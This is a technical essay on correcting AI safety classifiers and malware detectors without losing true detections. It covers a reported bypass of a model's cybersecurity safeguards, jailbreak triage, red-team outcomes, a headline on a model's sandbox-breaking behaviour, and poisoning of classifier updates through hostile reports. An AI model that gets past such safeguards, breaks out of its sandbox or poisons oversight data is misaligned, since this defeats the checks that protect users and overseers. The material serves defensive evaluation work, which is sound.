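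### July: one reported bypass

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, though Anthropic found that several weaker models could also do everything this exposed. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier.

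The new version blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. Anthropic also did not give a success rate for altered versions of the technique, where Peng and colleagues had found their defence weaker. The 99% figure therefore shows that the correction was reliable for the case it targeted, but is little evidence of its generality or locality.

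Rapid Response is a plausible model for this correction, but Anthropic did not say in the announcement how many examples it used or whether it generated variants. It has described such a process for the later Fable 5.1 classifiers. According to the system card, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, and repeatedly added attacks from automated testers.

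After the July release, Anthropic published a draft scale for deciding how urgently a reported jailbreak needs attention. It adds up four scores: how much the technique lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools is assigned the lowest of five levels. Based on Anthropic's own account of the June report, that case would probably have ranked at or near the lowest level. The export controls made it urgent anyway, and the correction caused more false alarms for users writing ordinary code.

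New cases reach Anthropic in several ways. The company opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws. Government testers in the United States and Britain had earlier found weaknesses in the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen the classifiers. Reports from every channel need some checking, since a hostile reporter could try to poison the data for the next update.

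For Fable 5, Anthropic also began to keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Some business customers disliked this. Anthropic planned to start letting enterprise customers keep the data in their own cloud storage in autumn 2026. By default, these customers would also do any human review themselves, so their false positives may go uncorrected unless they report them.

### August: new rules for biology

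The biology classifier had a different problem. Anthropic had designed it to block nearly everything in the field, and it was mostly doing so. A few reported false alarms, if added to the training data, would have contradicted a much larger number of existing examples, so Anthropic had to change the rules that determined the labels.

Those rules form the classifier's "constitution", a written description of what content to allow and block. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote it to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. It announced the new version on August 7, about two months after the launch. This was closer to fully retraining one small component than to correcting it from a single case, although Fable 5 itself stayed the same.

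In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now usually interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms and help people study biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers benefited much less.

### What an 85% reduction can hide

The number of fallbacks combines false alarms with correct detections:

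fallbacks = harmless requests × FPR + harmful requests × TPR

Because harmful requests are rare, the total number of flags is a very poor measure of the true positive rate (TPR). Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, including all 20 that were harmful. An update that reduced the total by 85% would leave 150 flags, which could include all 20 harmful requests or none of them.

| | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Total fallbacks | TPR |
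|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 980 | 20 | 1,000 | 100% |
| New classifier, good case | 130 | 20 | 150 | 100% |
| New classifier, bad case | 140 | 10 | 150 | 50% |

The bad case is a real possibility, because the correction in the malware experiment made the detector more lenient without making it better at telling harmless files from malicious ones.

Anthropic describes both kinds of change in August. It moved the classifier's boundary to let more requests pass, and it says the classifier had become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. If that improvement was large enough, the TPR may not have fallen. The detailed new rules make some improvement likely, but the announcement doesn't include separate measurements of the two effects.

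The company says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content, but it gives no true positive rate for either version. Publishing the overall rates for both versions, measured on the same harmful requests, would reveal very little to attackers, although a list of the requests that got through would help them.

The system card for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports how much harmful cybersecurity content the classifiers catch, but it has no corresponding section for biology. Its biology tests mainly measure what the model can do with its safeguards relaxed. Those results are useful for deciding how strict the classifier should be, but they don't measure how many harmful requests the August version lets through.

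The description of the 85% figure also changed. In August, it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says that the safeguards fire 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements can be true if such requests caused nearly all the fallbacks. If professional research caused a substantial share, the reduction across all fallbacks should be smaller than the reduction for elementary requests, because the classifier still stops most of that research.

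### Fewer cybersecurity false alarms in Fable 5.1

Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1. It also told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change: Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps defenders repair their own software. The classifiers still block searches in compiled programs, penetration testing and exploit writing. The new rules may therefore allow some requests that the old rules counted as correct detections. Anthropic does not say how much of the reduction is due to this change.

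Some of the September gain may only have reversed the effect of the July update, which had made false alarms more common. According to the system card, however, Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at its June launch. It remained more likely than Opus 5 to stop users, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

Anthropic tested how much harmful content the classifiers flag in cybersecurity, but not in biology. It reports that they "fully saturate" the cybersecurity test, meaning they caught essentially all of its harmful examples. This is good evidence against a large loss in detection, but a saturated test cannot show whether a classifier has become slightly weaker. In separate tests on samples of real traffic, Fable 5.1 blocked defensive programming and defensive searches for vulnerabilities less often than Fable 5 did.

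Anthropic also tested both models against an automated attacker, which could make up to 400 calls per attempt and return to an earlier point whenever the safeguards stopped it. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. The large model and its safeguards were both new, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it does measure the complete system an attacker would face.

Outside testers found no serious weakness. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the system and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by combining the model's answers with help from a weaker one. The company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information for two, both dual-use. Anthropic's evidence that it loosened the cybersecurity classifiers safely is therefore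 considerably stronger than its evidence for biology.

The loosening continued in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as those of the previous model. Multiplying this figure with the earlier 60% and 85% would be wrong, because it counts blocked requests, while one of the earlier figures counts interventions per session in a programming tool and the other concerns only biology.

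### When the request is not enough

Some errors will remain after any correction to the classifier. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The high-risk group includes penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day with their clients' permission. Whether such a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and what they have permission to do. If a tester and a criminal send the classifier identical text, no change to its weights can make it give them different verdicts.

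Anthropic makes exceptions for vetted organisations, which can apply to use Claude Mythos for security work or the life sciences. Mythos is the same model as Fable with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a recent expansion of both access programmes. The arrangement resembles a malware exception for a trusted signer. It covers new requests without further corrections and leaves the classifier unchanged for everyone else. But a criminal who takes over an approved account gets the same permissive safeguards as its owner.

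## Testing that true detections survive the correction

To find out whether a correction has made a classifier better or merely more lenient, an engineer runs the old and new versions on the same known harmful inputs and compares the verdicts one by one. The procedure is the same for a malware detector and a safety classifier:

1. Freeze a set of known harmful inputs before making the correction.
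2. Run both versions on every input in the set and save the scores.
3. Recalibrate the corrected version so that its FPR returns to the target.
4. Compare the two TPRs at that FPR.
5. Count the negative flips, meaning inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.
6. Repeat the comparison for each family of harmful inputs and for the site's own data.

The frozen set should not contain the reported file or close copies of it, and nobody should change the set after seeing the results. If an engineer removes a file as doubtful only because the new version missed it, the measured TPR rises even though the detector has not improved.

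An engineer who saves the scores can calculate results at both the new threshold and the old one, which stays in use at any site where the model is never recalibrated.

### The same false-positive rate for both versions

A detector can catch more malware simply by flagging more files, so comparing the TPRs of two versions means little unless their FPRs match. To match them, the engineer needs to set a separate threshold for each version, and the files used to set the thresholds affect the result.

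Researchers commonly plot the ROC curve on the test set and read off the TPR at the FPR they want. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, call this invalid because it assumes that the vendor knows which threshold will give that FPR on new files. They set thresholds on a separate validation set and measured both rates on the test set. For some models, the TPR at a given FPR differed between the two methods by more than 30% in relative terms, and the error generally grew as the FPR fell.

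The FPR on new files can also miss its target. In the same study, a group of decision-tree models with a target of 0.1% had an actual FPR of 0.149% on the test files, even though the researchers had aimed for 0.09% to leave a margin. They therefore propose a score that penalises any excess:

C = TPR − max(actual FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR

A detector with a TPR of 90% and an actual FPR of 0.11% scores 0.8 if the target FPR was 0.1%, but −9.1 if it was 0.01%.

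When testing a correction, the engineer should set the thresholds for the old and new versions on the same validation files and report each version's actual FPR on the test files. If the old version has an FPR of 0.09% and the new one 0.13%, part of any apparent gain in TPR comes from allowing more false alarms.

The macro experiment may have had this problem. Raff and colleagues report test-set FPRs of 0.0997% and 0.1005% for their two main MalConv models, which are so close to the target that the researchers may have set the thresholds on the test files. Raff and Holt also worked on the 2021 study, whose team reported that all the earlier malware research they knew of either made this mistake or did not describe its method.

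### Negative flips and their rate

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate (NFR) for updates to image classifiers:

NFR = (inputs that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all inputs tested)

A positive flip is an old error that the new version corrects. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate (NFR), so accuracy can stay stable, or drawdown small, even when there are many flips.

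This happens even between nearly identical models. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If only the first copy was right on half of those images, replacing it with the second would give an NFR of about 5.2%.

Flips matter in malware detection because attackers reuse old malware. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) write in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that a fairly small number of Android malware families dominate for years, and that slightly altered versions of them keep appearing. A detector that stops catching an old family exposes customers to it again, even if it has learned to catch a new family of the same size.

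Ghiani and colleagues calculate the NFR separately for malware and harmless apps. When they simply trained a detector further on each new batch of apps, the NFR was 3.17% for malware and 0.48% for harmless apps. Because nine in ten apps in that collection were harmless, a single rate for all apps would have been about 0.75%, less than a quarter of the malware rate.

Detectors with different error rates are harder to compare, because a version that makes few errors cannot have many negative flips. Yan and colleagues therefore also use a relative rate:

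relative NFR = NFR / (old accuracy × new error rate)

The denominator is the NFR expected if the two versions made errors independently. A local correction leaves most of the model unchanged, so its relative NFR should be far below 100%.

Testing only the files on which the old version had low confidence could miss many true detections that the correction turns into misses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates to openly available language models, using questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers became wrong, and the best predictor depended on the type of task.

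For a passive-aggressive update to the final layer, the engineer can calculate which files will flip. If x is the feature vector of the corrected false positive and z that of a malicious file, the update lowers the malicious file's score by t(x·z). With the threshold τ unchanged, the detector newly misses the file if

w·z ≥ τ and w·z − t(x·z) < τ

A malicious file with a high score can therefore flip if it resembles the corrected file closely enough. If no feature values are negative, the update cannot raise any score, so every flip among malicious files at the old threshold is negative, and positive flips appear only after recalibration.

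### A paired comparison

Suppose an engineer runs both versions on 2,000 malicious files, after recalibration, with these results:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 1,765 | 35 | 1,800 |
| Old version misses | 15 | 185 | 200 |
| Total | 1,780 | 220 | 2,000 |

The TPR has fallen from 90% to 89%. The NFR among malicious files is 35/2,000 = 1.75%, and the relative NFR is 1.75% / (90% × 11%), or about 18%. If the engineer added 100,000 harmless files that both versions classified the same way and calculated a single NFR for all the files, it would be only 0.03%.

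Let b be the number of newly missed files, c the number of newly caught ones and n the total. The standard error of the change in TPR is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(50 − 0.2) / 2,000 ≈ 0.35 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured loss of 1 point, so the true loss is probably between about 0.3 and 1.7 points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance alone could explain the difference. The 1,950 files on which both versions gave the same verdict provide no evidence about which version is better. If the versions had the same true TPR, each of the other 50 files would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

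z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √50 ≈ 2.83

If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.5% of the time, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Testing the classifier on the same files before and after the correction makes the test much more sensitive. If the engineer had measured 90% on one set of 2,000 files and 89% on a different set of the same size, the interval would run from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.9, so the result would be inconclusive. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) likewise uses McNemar's test to compare two algorithms that search the same set of compounds for active drugs. It also recommends the Bonett-Price interval, an adjusted version that is more reliable than the standard one. In the malware example, the adjustment changes the limits by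 only about 0.01 points.

When there are few flips, the version of McNemar's test used can affect the result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. In one of their medical examples, seven patients changed in one direction and one in the other. The usual test gave a p-value of 0.034, while the exact test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly, gave 0.070. They found the exact test too cautious and recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact two-sided p-value and gives 0.039 here. In 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, the mid-p version's rate of false findings never exceeded the intended 5%. For the 50 changed files, the usual test and the mid-p version both give about 0.005.

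A p-value above 0.05 does not show that true detections have survived. Suppose the new version misses nine additional files and catches five new ones. The measured loss is 0.2 points and z is only 1.07, but the interval extends to a loss of about 0.6 points. The engineer should set the largest acceptable loss in advance and approve the correction only if the whole interval stays below that limit. With a limit of half a point, neither correction would pass.

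### How many files are enough

If a detector shows no negative flips in 300 malicious files, the true NFR could still be almost 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the probability of seeing no flips would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying harms from medical treatments, gives the upper 95% limit as about 3/n when no events occur in n cases and n is larger than 30. To show that the NFR is below 0.1%, an engineer therefore needs about 3,000 malicious files with no flips.

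Detecting a small loss also takes many files. If the versions disagree on 2.5% of malicious files, as in the paired example, about 2,000 malicious files give an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 1 percentage point. The same chance of detecting a loss of half a point takes about 7,800.

Low FPRs are even harder to measure. Ten false alarms in 10,000 harmless files give an estimated FPR of 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. Two thresholds that both appear to meet the target could therefore have different true FPRs. The TPR at the target FPR is also uncertain, because the TPR can drop steeply as the FPR falls.

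Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on a TPR at a given FPR if the number of test files multiplied by that FPR is below 100. An FPR of 0.1% therefore requires at least 100,000 harmless files. If 100 of them trigger false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR is about 0.08% to 0.12%. An FPR of 0.01% requires at least a million harmless files, which few sites could supply on their own.

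These calculations assume that the files are independent, but malware often comes in campaigns of near-identical files whose verdicts tend to change together. If the 2,000 malicious files came from 200 campaigns of ten files each, and all ten received the same verdict, the effective sample size would be 200. The standard error would be about three times as large, and the interval would run from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.2. Keeping one file per campaign, or calculating the interval from campaigns instead of files, avoids this false precision.

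### Families and the site's own files

A small overall loss can be a large loss for one family. If 30 of the 35 newly missed files belonged to a family of 40, the detector would now miss three quarters of that family, although its total TPR fell by only 1 point. The engineer should therefore list every flip with its family, and examine families that could do serious damage, even if they contribute few files.

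Small families provide weak evidence. If all ten known examples of a family survive the correction, the true share of newly missed files could still be as high as 26%. Testing many families also produces false alarms. With a 5% error rate, tests on 50 families with no real loss will produce two or three on average. A sensible response to a suspicious result is to collect more files from that family and test again.

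The engineer should also report the TPR separately for malicious files that resemble the corrected false positive. These files are the most likely to flip, but they would hardly affect the overall TPR. After a final-layer update, the engineer can rank the known malicious files by x·z and test those with the highest values.

The site can measure its FPR by running both versions of the classifier on its own harmless files, without sending them anywhere. At 10,000 files a day, collecting 100,000 would take ten days, although many would be revisions of the same documents. The vendor's threshold may give a different FPR at the site, so the engineer should also compare the two versions at thresholds that give the same FPR there.

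The site will rarely have enough malware of its own to estimate the TPR precisely. Its confirmed past detections are still worth testing, because any that the corrected classifier now misses are threats that have already reached the site. To estimate the overall TPR, the engineer can set the threshold using the site's harmless files, then measure how many of the vendor's malicious files are detected at that threshold. This gives the TPR for the vendor's mix of malware, which may be quite different from the site's.

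### Repeated use of one test set

Engineers often try several corrections, for example by varying the margin, adding examples or editing a different layer, and test each version on the same frozen set. Each attempt is another chance for a harmful correction to pass by luck. If an engineer tests 20 harmful corrections and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 64%.

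The problem gets worse if engineers use earlier test results to design later versions, because they can gradually fit the correction to quirks of the test files, even if they never train on them.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated reusing test data to approve changes to medical software. The simulated developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes, checked each on the same 100 cases using a test with a 10% error rate, and built on any that passed. In 75% of runs, the test approved at least one inferior model. By the end, the AUC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 but had fallen by 0.025 on average.

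The remedy begins with limiting feedback. The developer learns only whether each version passed, so the number of possible histories is finite. There is one possible first test, two possible second tests (one after a pass and one after a failure), four possible third tests, and so on, for a total of 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests over fifteen rounds. Dividing an overall error limit of 10% equally among them would protect against any strategy the developer might use, but each test's limit would be only about 0.0003%, so few good updates would pass.

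Feng and colleagues therefore divide the limit unequally. They give more of it to the histories they consider likely, and when a version passes, they transfer its share to later tests. They also take into account that successive versions usually make similar errors. In their most effective method, the developer describes in advance how the model will be updated, and the test is less strict for versions that stay close to that plan. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 rounds, an average of 5.5 useful updates passed with this method, compared with two when the limit was divided equally. The final AUC was 0.80 with this method and 0.75 with equal division.

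Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, developed a similar method, REUSE, for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. REUSE compares the current version with each candidate, using an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test, and returns only the decision. For round t, after p earlier approvals and with K candidates per round, the error limit for each comparison is

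δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here α is the overall error limit, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways the p approvals could have fallen among the earlier rounds. With α = 5% and eight candidates, each first-round comparison gets an allowance of 0.16%. Dividing α equally over 200 rounds would give each comparison 0.003%. The method uses part of each allowance to estimate the size of the improvement.

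Sun and colleagues tested the method on a program that predicts forest cover types. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the process 30 times. They checked every approved change on 50,000 examples that no method had used.

| Rule for approving changes, with 2,000 test examples | Approvals per run | Approvals without real improvement, all runs | Final gain in accuracy |
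|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the test set | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| McNemar's test with a 5% limit each time | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| McNemar's test with an equal division of the limit | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Choosing the highest score gave almost the same final accuracy as REUSE, but nearly a fifth of the approved changes did not help. Repeating an ordinary McNemar test worked fairly well here, although it offers no guarantee for the whole series.

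A local correction needs a somewhat different test, because the engineer may accept a small loss in true positive rate to get fewer false alarms. The procedures of Feng and colleagues can use any valid p-value, including one for the hypothesis that the loss exceeds a chosen limit. The REUSE guarantee covers only real improvements, so an engineer would have to adapt the method before using it to test whether a loss is acceptable.

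A simpler remedy is to test each candidate on fresh data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) freezes each candidate before collecting a new test sample for it, so the candidate cannot adapt to its test data. The method must still divide the error limit among candidates. Malware vendors receive new samples every day, so the main obstacle is labelling them, though a rare family may not provide enough new files.

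Reusing a test set has often done less damage in practice than the theoretical worst case. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but differences between the old and new images explained most of the drop. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) also cites a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting.

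But Allouah and Duchi also show that detailed feedback increases the risk. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the published results to build a final entry. That entry falsely appeared to be the best in 48.5% of trials on average when the benchmark published only new record scores. The figure was 95.2% when the benchmark published each entry's results on every task unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on all of them. These were deliberate attacks, and the researchers leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

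Results for each malware family are this kind of detailed feedback. Engineers need them to find out what a correction broke, so a vendor should keep two sets of files. Engineers can examine every result on the development set. A separate tester uses the frozen set for the final decision and tells them only whether the correction passed. If the correction fails, the tester records the attempt and applies a stricter limit to the next one, or collects new files.

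### A check for sites without the training data

A customer who corrects a detector locally usually has neither the vendor's training data nor a large collection of malware, so Raff and colleagues designed a check that runs on an ordinary desktop computer. The vendor divides the feature vectors of its training files into 1,024 groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It gives the customer the centre of each group, the number of files in it and the share that are malicious. For a training set of about 881,000 documents, each group averages roughly 860.

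Before accepting a correction, the software scores each centre with the original weights and again with the proposed ones. It gives every file in a group its centre's score. If s is the size of a group and m its malware share, the group contributes s·m correct verdicts when the detector flags its centre and s·(1 − m) when it does not. The estimated accuracy is the total number of correct verdicts divided by the number of files.

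Suppose the vendor has only three groups:

| Group | Files | Malicious | Correct if flagged | Correct if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 5% | 30 | 570 |
| B | 300 | 90% | 270 | 30 |
| C | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |

The original model flags B and C, so the estimate is (570 + 270 + 60)/1,000 = 0.90. A correction that makes the detector label C harmless lowers the estimate to 0.88, and one that makes it label both B and C harmless lowers it to 0.64. Raff and colleagues suggest that a vendor might block updates that reduce the estimate by more than a chosen amount, such as 0.05. This limit would allow the first correction and block the second.

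To test whether the check detects dangerous updates, the researchers took files from the training set, swapped their labels and applied a passive-aggressive update to each. They compared the estimated change with the actual change in AUC on the large test set. The two had a strong linear relationship, and almost all points lay within the 95% limits around the fitted line. This is good evidence that the check can detect an update that severely damages the model, such as one that lowers the AUC by 0.5. It is much weaker evidence about small changes. The researchers also did not compare the estimate with the TPR at a fixed FPR in this test.

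The paper calls the result an estimate of the AUC, but the calculation gives an accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0. If every group contained exactly one file, the formula would simply count the correct verdicts. The AUC depends on how the detector ranks the files, which the formula does not use beyond checking whether each score is above or below 0. In the example, suppose the corrections lower the scores but keep B above C and C above A:

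| Groups flagged | Estimate | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.90 | 91.7% | 10.9% | 0.92 |
| B only | 0.88 | 75.0% | 4.7% | 0.92 |
| None | 0.64 | 0% | 0% | 0.92 |

The ranking does not change in any of the three cases, so neither does the AUC. Recalibration could therefore restore the lost detections in all three, although the estimate makes the damage in the last one look serious. On the other hand, the estimate falls by only 0.02 when TPR falls by 16.7 percentage points. A detector that flags nothing still gets 0.64, because 64% of the files are harmless.

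The estimate also does not show when the detector stops catching a small malware family. Group A contains 30 malicious files. The real detector may catch 20 of them because their scores are well above that of the group's centre. If a correction makes it miss all 20, the centre is still on the harmless side, so the estimate does not change. More groups would help, but a small family could still share a group with many harmless files.

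The mismatch is even larger at an FPR of 0.1%, where the detector is allowed to flag only one harmless file in 1,000, but a changed verdict on one centre changes the verdicts on hundreds of files. The vendor's actual threshold may also be far from 0. In the macro experiment, the TPR of about 58% at an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%, because about 41% of the documents were malicious. Raff and colleagues report a much higher accuracy at the threshold of 0, and it rose from 96.95% to 97.30% as they corrected the model. The cluster estimate also changed little and usually improved, so it would not have warned a customer that the TPR at the stricter threshold had fallen by half.

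The check is therefore useful for stopping extreme updates, but it cannot replace a test on known malware. For final-layer corrections, the vendor could let the customer run such a test on site by also supplying the feature vectors of a few thousand malicious files, labelled by family. These vectors remain valid after the update because the earlier layers do not change, and rescoring them takes very little time. Two thousand vectors of 128 four-byte numbers each would take up about one megabyte. The customer could then count negative flips by family without receiving any harmless documents from other companies.

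## Mislabelled, hostile and accumulating corrections

A frozen test set shows how a correction affects the classification of known files, but not whether the reported file was harmless. Raff and colleagues removed the cap from their update, so a mistaken report changes the model as much as a genuine one.

### Wrong labels

The detector in the earlier worked example had weights (1, 0.5, 0.5). Suppose an analyst reports the malicious file (2, 0, 1) as a false alarm. Its score is 2.5 and its squared length is 5, so t = 3.5/5 = 0.7, and the weights become (−0.4, 0.5, −0.2).

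| File | True label | Old score | After the uncapped update | After an update capped at C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1), the reported file | Malicious | 2.5 | −1 | 2 |
| (2, −1, 0) | Malicious | 1.5 | −1.3 | 1.1 |
| (0.5, 1, 0.5) | Malicious | 1.25 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| (1, 2, 2) | Harmless | 3 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| (1, 2, 1.5) | Harmless | 2.75 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Without a cap, the detector misses two of the three malicious files and still flags both harmless ones. With the cap, it catches all three.

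The cap slows down genuine corrections just as much, and it limits each update but not their total. Five reports that the same malicious file is safe would lower its score from 2.5 to 0, and the detector would stop flagging it. The right cap also depends on how many reports are wrong, which vendors seldom know. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) used simulated feedback with a known error rate, but acknowledges that real feedback arrives late, is biased towards some errors and has an unknown error rate.

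A limit on estimated damage, such as one based on the cluster check, lets most genuine corrections take full effect and blocks corrections that would harm the model broadly. But it doesn't test whether the label is right, so a wrong report about a small malware family can still take effect. A genuine correction may also exceed the limit if the harmless file it concerns closely resembles a lot of malware. In Raff and colleagues' design, the software marks such a file for an expert to examine.

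Of these safeguards, only expert review involves examining the file itself. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a strict form used in content moderation. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases over five rounds, and a batch entered the system only if their agreement exceeded 95%. Moderators later audited samples of newly logged cases. If two reviewers each mislabel 5% of files and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on only 0.25%. In practice, if one expert mislabels a file, the other is likely to mislabel it too, so a second reviewer helps less with the difficult files that matter most.

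Review takes time, so the correction is no longer immediate, and a customer may be unable to show the file to anyone outside. A reasonable compromise is to create an exception for the file's hash at once, so that a wrong correction affects only that file, and to change the weights only after a review.

Honest users may also disagree. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025) describes a Telegram-monitoring tool that stores users' feedback alongside the classifier's original labels and requires someone to resolve conflicts before an update. Resolving conflicts is particularly important for uncapped updates, because if two analysts give the same file opposite labels, the detector follows whichever report came last.

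### Hostile reports

Anyone who can report false positives can try to teach a detector to ignore something. Raff and colleagues left attacks out of their study, partly because simpler methods were meeting most attackers' needs in 2020, but a reporting channel is still open to abuse. Automated updates are also at risk, since *Rapid Poison* demonstrated in 2026 that attackers can poison the update data that a Rapid Response system generates.

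The first defence is proof of origin. A vendor can require each report to come from an authenticated customer and to include a signed record that the detector raised the alert on that customer's machine. For an in-house program, the development team can add its own signature or build record. These checks keep out outsiders, but not a malicious employee or someone using a stolen account. The 3CX case also shows that a genuine publisher can release a compromised program.

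Limiting where a correction applies reduces the damage from a false report. If the correction changes only the reporting customer's copy of the classifier, an attacker who controls one account can weaken only that copy. Before changing the model for everyone, the vendor could wait for similar reports from several unrelated customers. A company with one safety classifier for all users can't confine a correction to one user, so it needs stricter checks before each update.

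Quotas limit how much one account can change in a given period. A simple limit on the number of reports would penalise the customer with 505 false alarms a day, so the vendor should count files from the same program as one case. It should also limit the combined effect of an account's corrections, because one large update can do more harm than ten small ones.

A second reviewer helps only if they reach a verdict independently. They should examine the file and run their own tests before reading the reporter's explanation, since plausible explanations misled the language models in the company simulation.

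Finally, the vendor can check for unusual reports and hold them back. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check on the data for retraining a content-quality classifier at Pinterest. The software accepts a training batch only if its share of positive examples and its distribution of scores are close enough to those of normal traffic. Otherwise it adds ordinary examples. The researchers designed this check to prevent distorted training data rather than to stop attacks, but a vendor could apply a similar one to false-positive reports.

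Honest reports can look suspicious too. After a Patch Tuesday, many customers may suddenly report unfamiliar files with high scores, much as a coordinated attacker would. The vendor should therefore hold such reports for review and, in the meantime, add hash exceptions for files it has confirmed as harmless. A patient attacker could keep every report within the normal range, so the vendor also has to monitor the total change to the classifier.

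### Losses that add up

Suppose a vendor blocks any update that lowers estimated accuracy by more than 0.05. If the software compares each version with the one before it, six updates that each lower accuracy by 0.02 would all pass, for a total drop of 0.12. If it compares each version with the original model instead, it would block the third update, which brings the total drop to 0.06.

For this reason, Raff and colleagues measured every change against the original shared model. Their model needed at most five updates for the 58 documents, so a comparison with the previous version would have shown no change after most documents. The engineer should count negative flips against the original model too.

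With final-layer updates, there is a further reason to expect losses to accumulate. After n false-positive corrections, a file with the feature vector z has the score

w₀·z − t₁(x₁·z) − t₂(x₂·z) − … − tₙ(xₙ·z)

where w₀ contains the original weights. If no feature values are negative, none of the subtracted terms can be negative either, so the corrections never cancel out. Consider a malicious file with a score of 2.5 that loses 0.6 with each correction. It still scores 0.1 after four corrections, and the detector misses it after the fifth. A test of the fifth correction alone would blame that update for a loss to which all five contributed equally. Recalibration recovers such a file only if it still scores above nearly all harmless ones.

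### Corrections that undo each other

A later correction can also bring back an error that an earlier one fixed. Fu and Li warn of this in methods whose changes affect the whole network. With a passive-aggressive update, the engineer can calculate when it will happen. The first correction gives the harmless file x a score of −1. Later correcting a missed malicious file z raises that score by t(x·z). If the increase is more than 1, the false alarm returns, as it did in the earlier worked example.

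If no feature values are negative, two false-positive corrections cannot undo each other, because each one lowers scores. Conflicts arise when the same model receives corrections for both false positives and missed malware.

Replaying all past corrections reveals such conflicts. The software stores each corrected file's feature vector and intended label, then scores all of them again after every update. With 200 stored corrections and 128 weights, this takes only 25,600 multiplications. If an update changes the network's earlier layers, the software has to recalculate the feature vectors from the corrected files, which Raff and colleagues' design already saves in a local database.

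If the replay finds a conflict, the engineer can solve for all the corrections together, starting from the original weights:

minimise ½|w′ − w₀|² subject to yᵢ(w′·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every past correction i

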